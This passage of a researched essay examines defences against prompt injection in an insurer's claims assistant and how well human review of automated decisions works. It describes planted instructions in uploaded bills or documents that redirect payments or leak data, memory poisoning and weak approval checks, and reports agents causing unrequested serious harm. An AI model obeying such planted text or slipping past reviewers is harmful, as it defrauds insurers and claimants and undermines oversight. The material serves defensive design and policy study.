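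The design also requires people to write the rules, and rules that are too strict will interrupt users with requests for approval. Tasks also become harder when the steps depend on what a document contains. For example, if a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests, the email has to influence the agent's actions, and CaMeL blocks that influence.

### Two models for the claims assistant

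The insurer could apply the dual LLM pattern by splitting its assistant in two. A reading model receives one uploaded bill at a time, has no tools and can return only these fields:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Garage | A name from the insurer's list, or "unknown" |
| Date of repair | A valid date |
| Type of damage | One of 20 codes |
| Total | A positive amount in dollars |
| Legible | Yes or no |

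Ordinary software rejects any answer that does not fit. It takes the claim number from the folder where the bill arrived and the bank account from the claimant's record. A planning model receives the checked fields, but not the bill, and either proposes a payment or sends the claim to a reviewer. The payment system still enforces the $500 limit.

An instruction in the bill to pay a different account now has no effect, because no field can carry an account number to the planner. The bill also can't make the assistant email another claimant's receipts, because the reading model has no access to email or other files. An instruction to approve every later bill from the same garage fails too, as long as the insurer starts a fresh copy of the reading model for each file.

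An instruction on a $45 bill to report the total as $450 would still work if the reading model obeyed it, because $450 is a valid number below the limit. The insurer would lose $405. A separate program that reads the printed total without using a language model could catch the discrepancy. It would not help if the fraudster had printed $450 on the bill, but that is ordinary forgery, which insurers faced before they had AI. The pattern limits what an injection can achieve to roughly what a forged bill could.

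The drawback is that some honest claims do not fit the form. A garage might write that it will refund part of the bill, or a claimant might explain that two bills cover the same repair. If this affected 5 per cent of the claims that the assistant now pays itself, another 320 a month would go to the reviewers. Their load would rise from 3,600 files to 3,920, and the time available for each would fall from eight minutes to a little over seven. If the insurer added a field for free-text notes and the planner could read them, an attacker could use the notes to send it instructions.

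### Meta's Rule of Two

Smaller organisations may want a rule they can apply without redesigning an agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

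An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta credits Willison's three conditions for data theft as an inspiration, but its rule is broader because the third property includes any change to data or systems. An agent that can pay a false claim therefore falls under the rule even if it cannot send data out. The original claims assistant has all three properties. Splitting it in two lets one model read the untrustworthy bills while another has the power to act. Strictly speaking, the planner still receives untrustworthy input, since an attacker can influence the total. The insurer would have to argue that its field checks and payment limit are reliable validation, which is a weak argument when the total is false.

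Meta uses an email assistant to illustrate three ways to defend against prompt injection. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, run in a test environment without private data, or send email only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Each restriction blocks the attack at a different point. But even a trusted sender can forward an attacker's text without noticing it.

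An agent can also change its configuration during a session. For example, it might first browse the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An injection it picked up while browsing would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send private data out. Starting a new session clears the context, including any injection, unless the agent keeps a memory between sessions. Microsoft's red team planted instructions in such a memory.

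Meta does not present the rule as complete. The rule does not address ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, and an agent that follows it can still give a user false information from a malicious page. It also works poorly for agents that run in the background, where stopping to wait for a person is disruptive or ineffective. Meta hopes that oversight agents may eventually do some of the checking, but using another AI model as supervisor would bring back the kind of uncertainty the rule was meant to avoid.

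### Restricted product modes

Some products let customers choose tighter limits without building anything. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a setting in February for ChatGPT's enterprise, education and healthcare plans. In June the company began extending it to personal and smaller business accounts. OpenAI intends Lockdown Mode for people with unusual security needs, such as executives and security teams, and considers it unnecessary for most users.

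Lockdown Mode mainly blocks ways for data to leave. An agent that can browse freely can leak a secret by requesting a web address that contains it, because the website's owner can read the request in the server's log. With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web and disables agent mode and deep research, a feature that searches many sources. The customer gives up current web pages and much of ChatGPT's usefulness as an agent.

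OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* states that injections can still reach the model through stored pages or uploaded files and make an answer wrong. OpenAI also does not guarantee that the mode prevents all data theft. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent, and users with personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat.

In workspaces that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every connected app, so protection depends largely on the administrator. OpenAI advises administrators not to let users in this mode write through an app, even a trusted one, if an attacker might see the result. For example, if ChatGPT can add comments to a document that outside contractors also read, a planted instruction could make it copy a confidential figure into a comment. The data would then have left the organisation without ChatGPT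 visiting a website.

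## What counts as human intervention in a final decision

Meta's Rule of Two relies on human approval for the riskiest agents, but a person can take part in a process without deciding anything. A reviewer who can only watch, or who approves whatever the system proposes, leaves the decision to the system.

### Five arrangements

The insurer could divide the work of refusing claims between its assistant and its staff in five ways.

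| Arrangement | How a refusal would happen | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides with AI advice | The assistant summarises the file and a reviewer decides | The reviewer |
| A person approves each proposal | The assistant proposes a refusal, which waits until a reviewer allows it | The reviewer, if saying no is a realistic option |
| A person supervises and can stop the system | The assistant refuses claims while a supervisor watches | The assistant, unless the supervisor steps in |
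| A person reviews on appeal | The assistant refuses the claim, and a reviewer looks again if the claimant objects | The reviewer for those who appeal, the assistant for everyone else |
| A person only sets the rules | Managers write the rules and the assistant applies them | The managers, if the rule alone settles the case; otherwise the assistant |

The insurer currently has reviewers approve each proposed refusal. This differs from taking advice mainly because the reviewer starts from an answer, whereas someone taking advice can read the bill and form a view before looking at the assistant's summary. In *Use and outputs*, New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE) warns of this danger, called automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

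A supervisor with a stop control can halt the system but does not control the decision on each claim. If the assistant refused 20 claims an hour and the supervisor noticed a fault after three hours, 60 claimants would already have been refused. Appeals put a person in charge of the decision, but only for claimants who appeal. If the assistant wrongly refused 100 claims and ten claimants appealed, 90 wrong refusals would stand even if the reviewer decided every appeal correctly.

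Rules that managers write in advance are harder to classify. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards to accept. According to the ICO, the software that rejects a card only applies a decision a person has already made. But the ICO does not count designing a system as involvement in the system's later decisions about people. By this reasoning, if an insurer's managers write a rule to refuse every claim dated before the policy began, they have made the decision to refuse those claims, even when an AI assistant applies the rule. The assistant makes the decision itself if it refuses a claim because the damage looks older than the claimant says.

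The phrase "human in the loop" does not capture these differences. MBIE uses it both for a person who makes every final decision and for one who oversees only risky or low-confidence results. If a supplier promises a human in the loop, the deployer still needs to find out what that person does.

### Decisions about people and risky actions by agents

Data protection and employment law mostly call for human involvement when a decision has serious consequences for someone, such as a refused loan or a dismissal. Guidance on agents calls for it when an action is risky because a mistake could do serious harm. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the six cyber agencies want human approval before an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records.

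If deleting a firewall log affects no customer, the law on automated decisions does not require anyone to approve it. Refusing a loan costs the bank little and is easy to reverse, so it might never reach an approval gate designed for risky actions. European law still requires human involvement in the refusal unless a legal exception applies.

The two tasks also need different people. An engineer who knows which backups exist can approve a deletion without hearing from anyone outside the company, whereas a loan reviewer has to understand the applicant's circumstances. Some actions fall under both sets of rules. If an agent deletes a benefit claimant's record and this stops the payments, the engineer's approval of the deletion does not count as a review of the claimant's entitlement. The claimant also could not use the guidance on agents to demand a review, because that guidance is voluntary.

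### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such processing includes profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as health or ability to pay. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

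The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision, which would make it partly human. The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the EU's highest court considered a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

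The Court held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. All sides accepted that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and found the effect significant because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The score was therefore itself an automated decision, at least where a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the Court took this description of lenders' behaviour from the German court that referred the case.

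The judges also wanted to ensure that applicants could get an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, and the bank generally would not have the information to do so. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs to qualify for one of the exceptions, and the German court had serious doubts that German law provided a valid one.

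The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the plan, describes it as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among member governments omitted the proposal, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 applies unchanged until the two sides agree on a new text.

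### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the AI Act, one of the postponed duties for high-risk systems, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

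Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to make each decision. A bank could comply by letting a credit model decide alone while a trained supervisor watches and can intervene, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still forbid this. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

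### The British approach

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22. Organisations may now automate most kinds of significant decision if they provide safeguards. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

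People subject to an automated decision must receive information about it and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) defines human intervention as a review that somebody requests after an automated decision, and distinguishes it from human involvement, which is a person's part in making the decision. The organisation must act on a request within one month, which it can extend by up to two months if the case is complex.

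Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement are that the reviewer assesses the decision before it takes effect, has the discretion and authority to change it, understands the system's logic and limits, and takes the relevant data into account. Reviewers should do this for every decision, so spot checks do not count. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), these criteria were still a consultation draft in mid-2026, and the ICO plans to use them in a statutory code. Ministers can also define meaningful involvement through regulations.

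The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. Decisions would therefore not count as entirely automated even if the official who had that opportunity never used it.

The new safeguards do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement, so an applicant whose file a person has meaningfully reviewed cannot use them to demand an explanation or a second review. A firm may therefore benefit from adding a reviewer who does just enough to count as meaningfully involved. In a draft impact assessment from May 2026, the ICO noted evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful involvement inconsistently.

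### California's two sets of rules

California's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 on automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The rules don't cover a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must tell people in advance and usually let them opt out, although it can sometimes offer an appeal to a qualified person instead. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

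On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom also signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. He had vetoed an earlier bill, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The new law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers discipline and dismissal, but not hiring.

Employers may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one *primarily*, a person must corroborate the result. *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) suggests doing this with personnel files, examples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employee must receive a written notice with a person's contact details, and can ask for a description of the data about them that the system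 used.

This requires more than a signature, but its weakness is that the law also lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the data that produced it. If a broken scanner makes a warehouse worker look idle and the system recommends dismissal, a manager who checks the recommendation against the scanner's records will find that they match.

The law also does not define "primarily relies", and litigation is likely to test the term, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. The burden of proof helps employees, because once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty of $500 per violation is small for a large company, but a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

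### Authority, competence, information and time

These texts set much the same conditions in different words. The table includes guidance on Article 22 from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection regulators. The ICO quotes this guidance in an older post.

| Rules | Authority | Competence | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Data Protection Board | Can change the decision | Has the capability to do so | Assesses the relevant data thoroughly |
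| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can disregard or reverse the output | Has training and understands the system's limits | Can interpret the output correctly |
| ICO draft | Has discretion and authority to alter the decision | Has suitable training and qualifications | Takes into account the data and factors behind the decision |
| California privacy regulations | Can make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret the output | Reviews the output and other relevant information |
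| SB 947 | Can prevent use of the output by rejecting it | No requirement | Uses the data behind the output or other supporting material |

Reviewers need the authority to override the system in practice as well as on paper. Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, summarises early ICO advice that reviewers should be confident they will not suffer for overriding the system. If a bank lets loan officers overrule a score but asks them to justify every exception to their manager, it is safer for them to agree with the score.

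None of these rules sets a minimum time, but reviewers cannot consider information that they have no time to read. Suppose a typical refused claim comes with 3,000 words of bills, letters and policy terms. Reading them at 250 words a minute takes 12 minutes, but the insurer's reviewers have eight minutes per file. Reading all 3,600 files would take 720 hours a month. The three reviewers have 480, so the insurer would need four and a half reviewers. It could instead send them fewer files, but then the assistant would make more of the decisions.

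A reviewer needs all four at once. For example, a senior doctor with full authority cannot use experience to make up for having no access to the patient's notes.

### A score that the lender nearly always follows

How often loan officers agree with a score doesn't show whether they are making the decision. Officers at two lenders might both follow a low score 98 times out of 100. At one lender, the officer reads the applicant's bank statements and covering letter, and usually agrees because the score is usually right. At the other, the officer glances at the score and accepts it.

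Data Protection Report explains that, under the ICO's 2019 advice, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. The careful lender can demonstrate this with notes of what its officer read and why she agreed, but the other lender has only a log of clicks, so its decisions may count as solely automated.

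In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU considered how much the score influenced the outcome, not how attentively the bank's staff had read it. A score from an outside agency could therefore count as a decision even if the lender's staff review it carefully. However, the judges were worried about a case with three parties, in which the agency that calculated the score would otherwise owe the applicant nothing. I think applying the judgment in the same way to a lender's own score would stretch it, because the applicant can demand an explanation from the lender.

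### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, spent an average of about 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused through a software-assisted process. Cigna disputed the report. The case is a useful test of the four conditions, although the GDPR does not govern how an American insurer treats American patients.

The doctors had medical training and presumably the formal authority to reject the software's proposals, but they had too little time. At 1.2 seconds each, a doctor gets through 3,000 claims an hour, and the reviewers in the constructed example have 400 times as long per file. Nobody can open a patient's notes at that speed, so the doctors would have lacked information too. The average may hide variation, but that makes little difference here, because a doctor who spent ten minutes on one claim would have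 to spend no time on 499 others to average 1.2 seconds.

An insurer could argue that the software in such a process only applied a fixed rule, such as never covering a certain test for a certain illness. If so, the people who wrote the rule made the decision, as with the payment cards, and the doctor's signature added nothing. The insurer should then defend the refusal as its own rule and not present it as a doctor's judgement of the case. If the refusal depends on whether this patient needed the test, the insurer cannot settle it in advance with a rule.

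Another new Californian law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. That ban would do little to stop a professional from signing without reading.

### A reviewer who sees only selected cases

In MBIE's example of good practice, an AI system scans transactions for signs of fraud and passes the riskiest to an analyst, who makes the final decision. This works for customers whose payments might be blocked, as long as the system blocks nothing itself and payments the analyst never sees go through.

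Suppose a model ranks 1,000 job applicants and shows a recruiter only the top 50. She reads all 50 applications carefully and interviews ten people. She decided the outcome for those 50, but the model alone rejected the other 950. In its recruitment report, the ICO considers whether a human can exercise real influence over a decision before it takes effect. The recruiter had no such influence over the 950 rejections.

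The test is therefore whether a person reviews every case that ends badly for somebody. The claims assistant seems to pass because it cannot refuse a claim. But it could pay $200 on a $300 claim, and the insurer's log would record this as a payment, though the claimant might reasonably call it a refusal of $100. A $100 shortfall may not be significant enough for the law to apply, but the insurer should still send underpayments to a reviewer if it wants people to make all decisions against claimants.

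A system can also select what a reviewer sees within a case. If the assistant's summary leaves out a letter that explains why two bills cover the same repair, the reviewer will probably refuse the second bill. She needs access to the original documents and enough time to read them when something looks odd.

### The case for requiring a person

The legal tests define human involvement, but not why it is desirable. The usual argument is that somebody must be answerable for a serious decision, that people can respond to unusual circumstances, and that those affected are owed a hearing. If these claims are true, it seems that a person should make the final decision.

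A person must be answerable for the final decision, because a model cannot be fired or give evidence in court. If no person made the decision, the manager can blame the model, the provider can blame the manager's settings, and the applicant has nobody to hold to account.

However, an organisation can be answerable without putting a person in every decision. MBIE tells businesses that they are responsible for their decisions whatever technology they use. A reviewer can even make accountability worse, because if an overworked employee signs a bad refusal, the insurer can blame her for a fault in a model that senior managers chose. Supporters of human decisions can reply that answering for a decision includes giving the reasons for it. A person who considered the case can report her reasons, while a company that followed a score may only be able to guess at them. This is a good reply where the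 model is opaque, but it supports requiring companies to use systems they can explain at least as strongly as it supports putting a person in every decision.

**People can respond to unusual circumstances.** In Zunger's example, a credit model counts consultants' short contracts as unstable employment. The consultants might do better with a loan officer who understands how they work. No designer can foresee every such case, but a person can notice when a rule makes no sense in a particular one.

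The same discretion also lets in prejudice, fatigue and inconsistency. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* that simple statistical methods usually predict at least as well as expert judgement. Suppose a model gets 40 of 1,000 decisions wrong. Reviewers correct 20 of these, but they also wrongly reverse 3 per cent of the 960 correct decisions, or about 29, so total errors rise from 40 to 49. To reduce the total, they would have to wrongly reverse no more than about 2 per cent of the correct decisions. The value of the premise depends on whether real reviewers do better or worse than this, which is an empirical question.

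Automated systems are not always more consistent than people, either. A fixed scoring formula treats identical applications identically, but MBIE notes that language models are likely to give different answers to the same prompt. A consistent model can also repeat the same mistake in every case. Human errors vary more from case to case, which makes them harder for applicants to predict but less likely to exclude a whole group.

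The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) accepts that automated systems can make decisions far more efficiently and at a far greater scale than humans can, but calls their use for life-changing decisions hazardous without proper oversight. Both points are compatible with sending only unusual cases to people. But the system then has to identify which cases are unusual, and it may classify the consultants' applications as ordinary.

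**Those affected are owed a hearing.** Someone about to lose a job or a benefit should be able to put their side to a person who can understand it and change the outcome. The preamble to the GDPR supports this by listing the rights to express a point of view, obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. Unlike the claim about unusual circumstances, this one applies even when the decision is correct, because a dismissed worker may still feel wronged if nobody listened to her.

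One objection is that a hearing is valuable only if it leads to better decisions, and that many people would prefer a quick, accurate answer from a machine to a slow, mistaken one from an official. This is probably true of small insurance claims. It is less convincing for dismissals, where people also care about how their employer treats them. A language model could take a worker's statement and respond to each point, but someone who thinks a hearing is a matter of respect will not accept this as a substitute, and measuring the model's accuracy would not settle the disagreement.

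A stronger objection is that a hearing can come after the decision. An appeal to a person satisfies the premise even if no person made the original decision, and Britain has broadly chosen this route. But the weaknesses of appeals then matter a great deal, because people who are ill, busy or unsure of their rights may never appeal.

The premises therefore support requiring a person in every decision only under certain conditions, and most strongly where the harm is serious, circumstances vary widely and an appeal would come too late. A wrongly frozen bank account, one of the ICO's examples of a potentially significant decision, can within days leave someone unable to pay the rent, while the bank may have a month to respond to a complaint. Waiting for a person to approve every freeze would also do harm, because a thief could empty the account in the meantime. The bank could let the system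 freeze the account immediately for a few hours and require a person to decide whether to extend the freeze.

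## Whether human review catches errors

A reviewer can have the authority, competence, information and time that the law asks for and still approve a wrong decision. One cause is automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a forged receipt because the claims assistant did not flag it, and a commission error by agreeing to refuse a claim as late although a postmark in the file shows it arrived on time.

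Psychologists documented automation bias in aviation long before current AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that researchers mainly treat it as a problem of attention. Tiredness, a heavy workload and a badly designed screen can all contribute. People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which they trust an algorithm less than a person even after seeing evidence that the algorithm is more accurate.

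To measure automation bias, researchers can give some participants wrong advice and compare them with others who handle the same cases without advice. The second group shows how often people make the same mistakes unaided. If 30 per cent of reviewers wrongly refuse a difficult claim on their own, and 50 per cent do so when the assistant recommends refusal, the advice has raised the error rate by 20 percentage points. Other experiments compare people alone, the AI alone, and people who receive the AI's advice. These show whether people with AI advice make better decisions than either alone, but not why.

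### Catching errors and overruling correct advice

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well observers tell a real signal from noise, uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers overturn, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations they overturn.

Suppose 180 (5 per cent) of the 3,600 recommendations the claims assistant sends to reviewers each month are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of these errors correct 108 of them. If they also overrule 3 per cent of the 3,420 correct recommendations, they introduce about 103 new errors. The 480 hours of review then reduce the number of wrong decisions only from 180 to 175, and reviewers are right in about 51 per cent of the cases where they overrule the assistant.

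The theory assumes that each file leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, which is higher on average when the recommendation is wrong. The reviewer overturns a recommendation when the suspicion passes a threshold. A reviewer's ability to tell the two kinds of file apart is called sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the insurer's reviewers, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.88), or about 2.13. The table shows the results if the threshold moves while this ability stays the same.

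| Reviewers | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Slow to overturn | 72 (40%) | 29 (0.8%) | 137 |
| As in the example | 108 (60%) | 103 (3%) | 175 |
| Quick to overturn | 144 (80%) | 335 (9.8%) | 371 |

If the insurer told its reviewers to be more suspicious, they would catch more errors, but the total number of wrong decisions would more than double. Correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so overturning even a slightly larger share of the correct ones would add many wrong decisions. Better evidence or more time could instead help reviewers tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. If they still caught 60 per cent of errors but overturned only 1 per cent of correct recommendations, there would be 106 wrong decisions.

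The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. If the assistant mostly errs by refusing honest claims, and the reviewers mostly err by paying invalid ones, the insurer might count each error the reviewers miss as three times as harmful as each one they introduce. With that weight, the reviewers in the original example do better than either the slow or the quick ones. The insurer has to choose the weight before anyone can decide how suspicious the reviewers should be.

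The calculation also requires a known right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, who apply signal detection to human oversight. A provider of recruitment software promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 per cent, which breaks the promise. But selecting one more woman would have closed the gap, and a reviewer may judge the selection fair. If the provider, the employer and a court each define fairness differently, nobody can say whether the reviewer caught an error or missed one.

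### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of three-way comparisons, but it is now dated because it covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments and expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

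People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a normal curve, the average combination would fall at about the 41st percentile of the better party's performance. The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) in tasks where participants chose between fixed options, as a claims reviewer does.

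The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. One group of researchers used the same experimental design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI also scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI's answer.

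Organisations usually automate a task when they think the machine will do it better, which makes oversight difficult. As Green points out, reviewers then have to check a machine that outperforms them, and judging whether its prediction is right can be harder than making one from scratch.

The participants included doctors, students and people recruited online for small paid tasks, and the type of participant made no significant difference. Most researchers used their own experimental platforms, which may not resemble a workplace. The results varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute almost 98 per cent of the variation to differences between the studies rather than to chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular insurer or bank.

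*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a mental arithmetic test and decided how much of a small loan to repay.

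In this experiment, 460 professionals decided alone. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The professionals were equally likely to follow either model, even though the researchers had told those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Human oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because people overrode its advice to suit their own preferences.

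The decisions involved real money, but only a little. HR staff earned €6.00 on average and bankers €4.40, depending on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the applicants received a few euros too. The payments rewarded professionals for choosing productive or reliable applicants, not for treating applicants fairly. A professional who followed the generic model may have read its advice carefully and decided that following it would earn them more. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, so closer attention alone would probably not have solved the problem. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

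Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer experiment on how well people review an agent's actions. In a test environment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

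In auto mode, a separate AI classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The testers would have added little as a second check, because they refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. That is about 5 per cent, a lower rate than for the commands it blocked.

The dangerous command never ran, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose, so people at work might be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. It does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands or whether the dangerous command appeared at random times. If the timing was not random, the fall to 5 per cent might partly reflect differences between people with long and short sessions. Even with these limitations, 13.6 per cent is very low for commands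 that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The stakes were real this time, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

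### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its earlier figure, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93 per cent. The company attributes such rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone does not show whether reviewers catch errors. If 3 per cent of commands deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97 per cent, and so does someone who refuses 3 per cent at random. In the insurer's case, perfect reviewers would agree with the assistant 95 per cent of the time. The reviewers who introduce almost as many errors as they correct agree with it 94 per cent of the time, so their managers could not detect the problem from the agreement rate.

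People may also approve actions freely because they supervise in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic explains that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

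The Decoder interprets the same figures less favourably, noting that experienced users give Claude much more freedom but do not intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but about nine in ten turns still ran without interruption. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching a mistake. In a sample that Claude classified, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

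Whether the missing approvals matter depends on what the agent can do. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. A programmer who checks the finished code can still undo most mistakes, but an insurer whose agent sends payments can rely less on reversing them afterwards.

Independent logs from real coding sessions suggest that users often challenge an AI agent's work. In *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns and pushed back against its work after about 46 per cent of prompts. They did so about equally often when vibe coding, which means relying on the agent to write all the code. Yet vibe-coded changes introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone. Users can object often and still miss security flaws, which may not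 be noticeable in a program that appears to work.

### Green's argument

Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. He adds that the policies make matters worse by letting governments rely on a safeguard that does not work when they adopt flawed algorithms.

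His evidence for the first claim includes police in London who overturned too few of a facial recognition system's wrong matches. They judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk scores, but for poor reasons. They typically did so to detain defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

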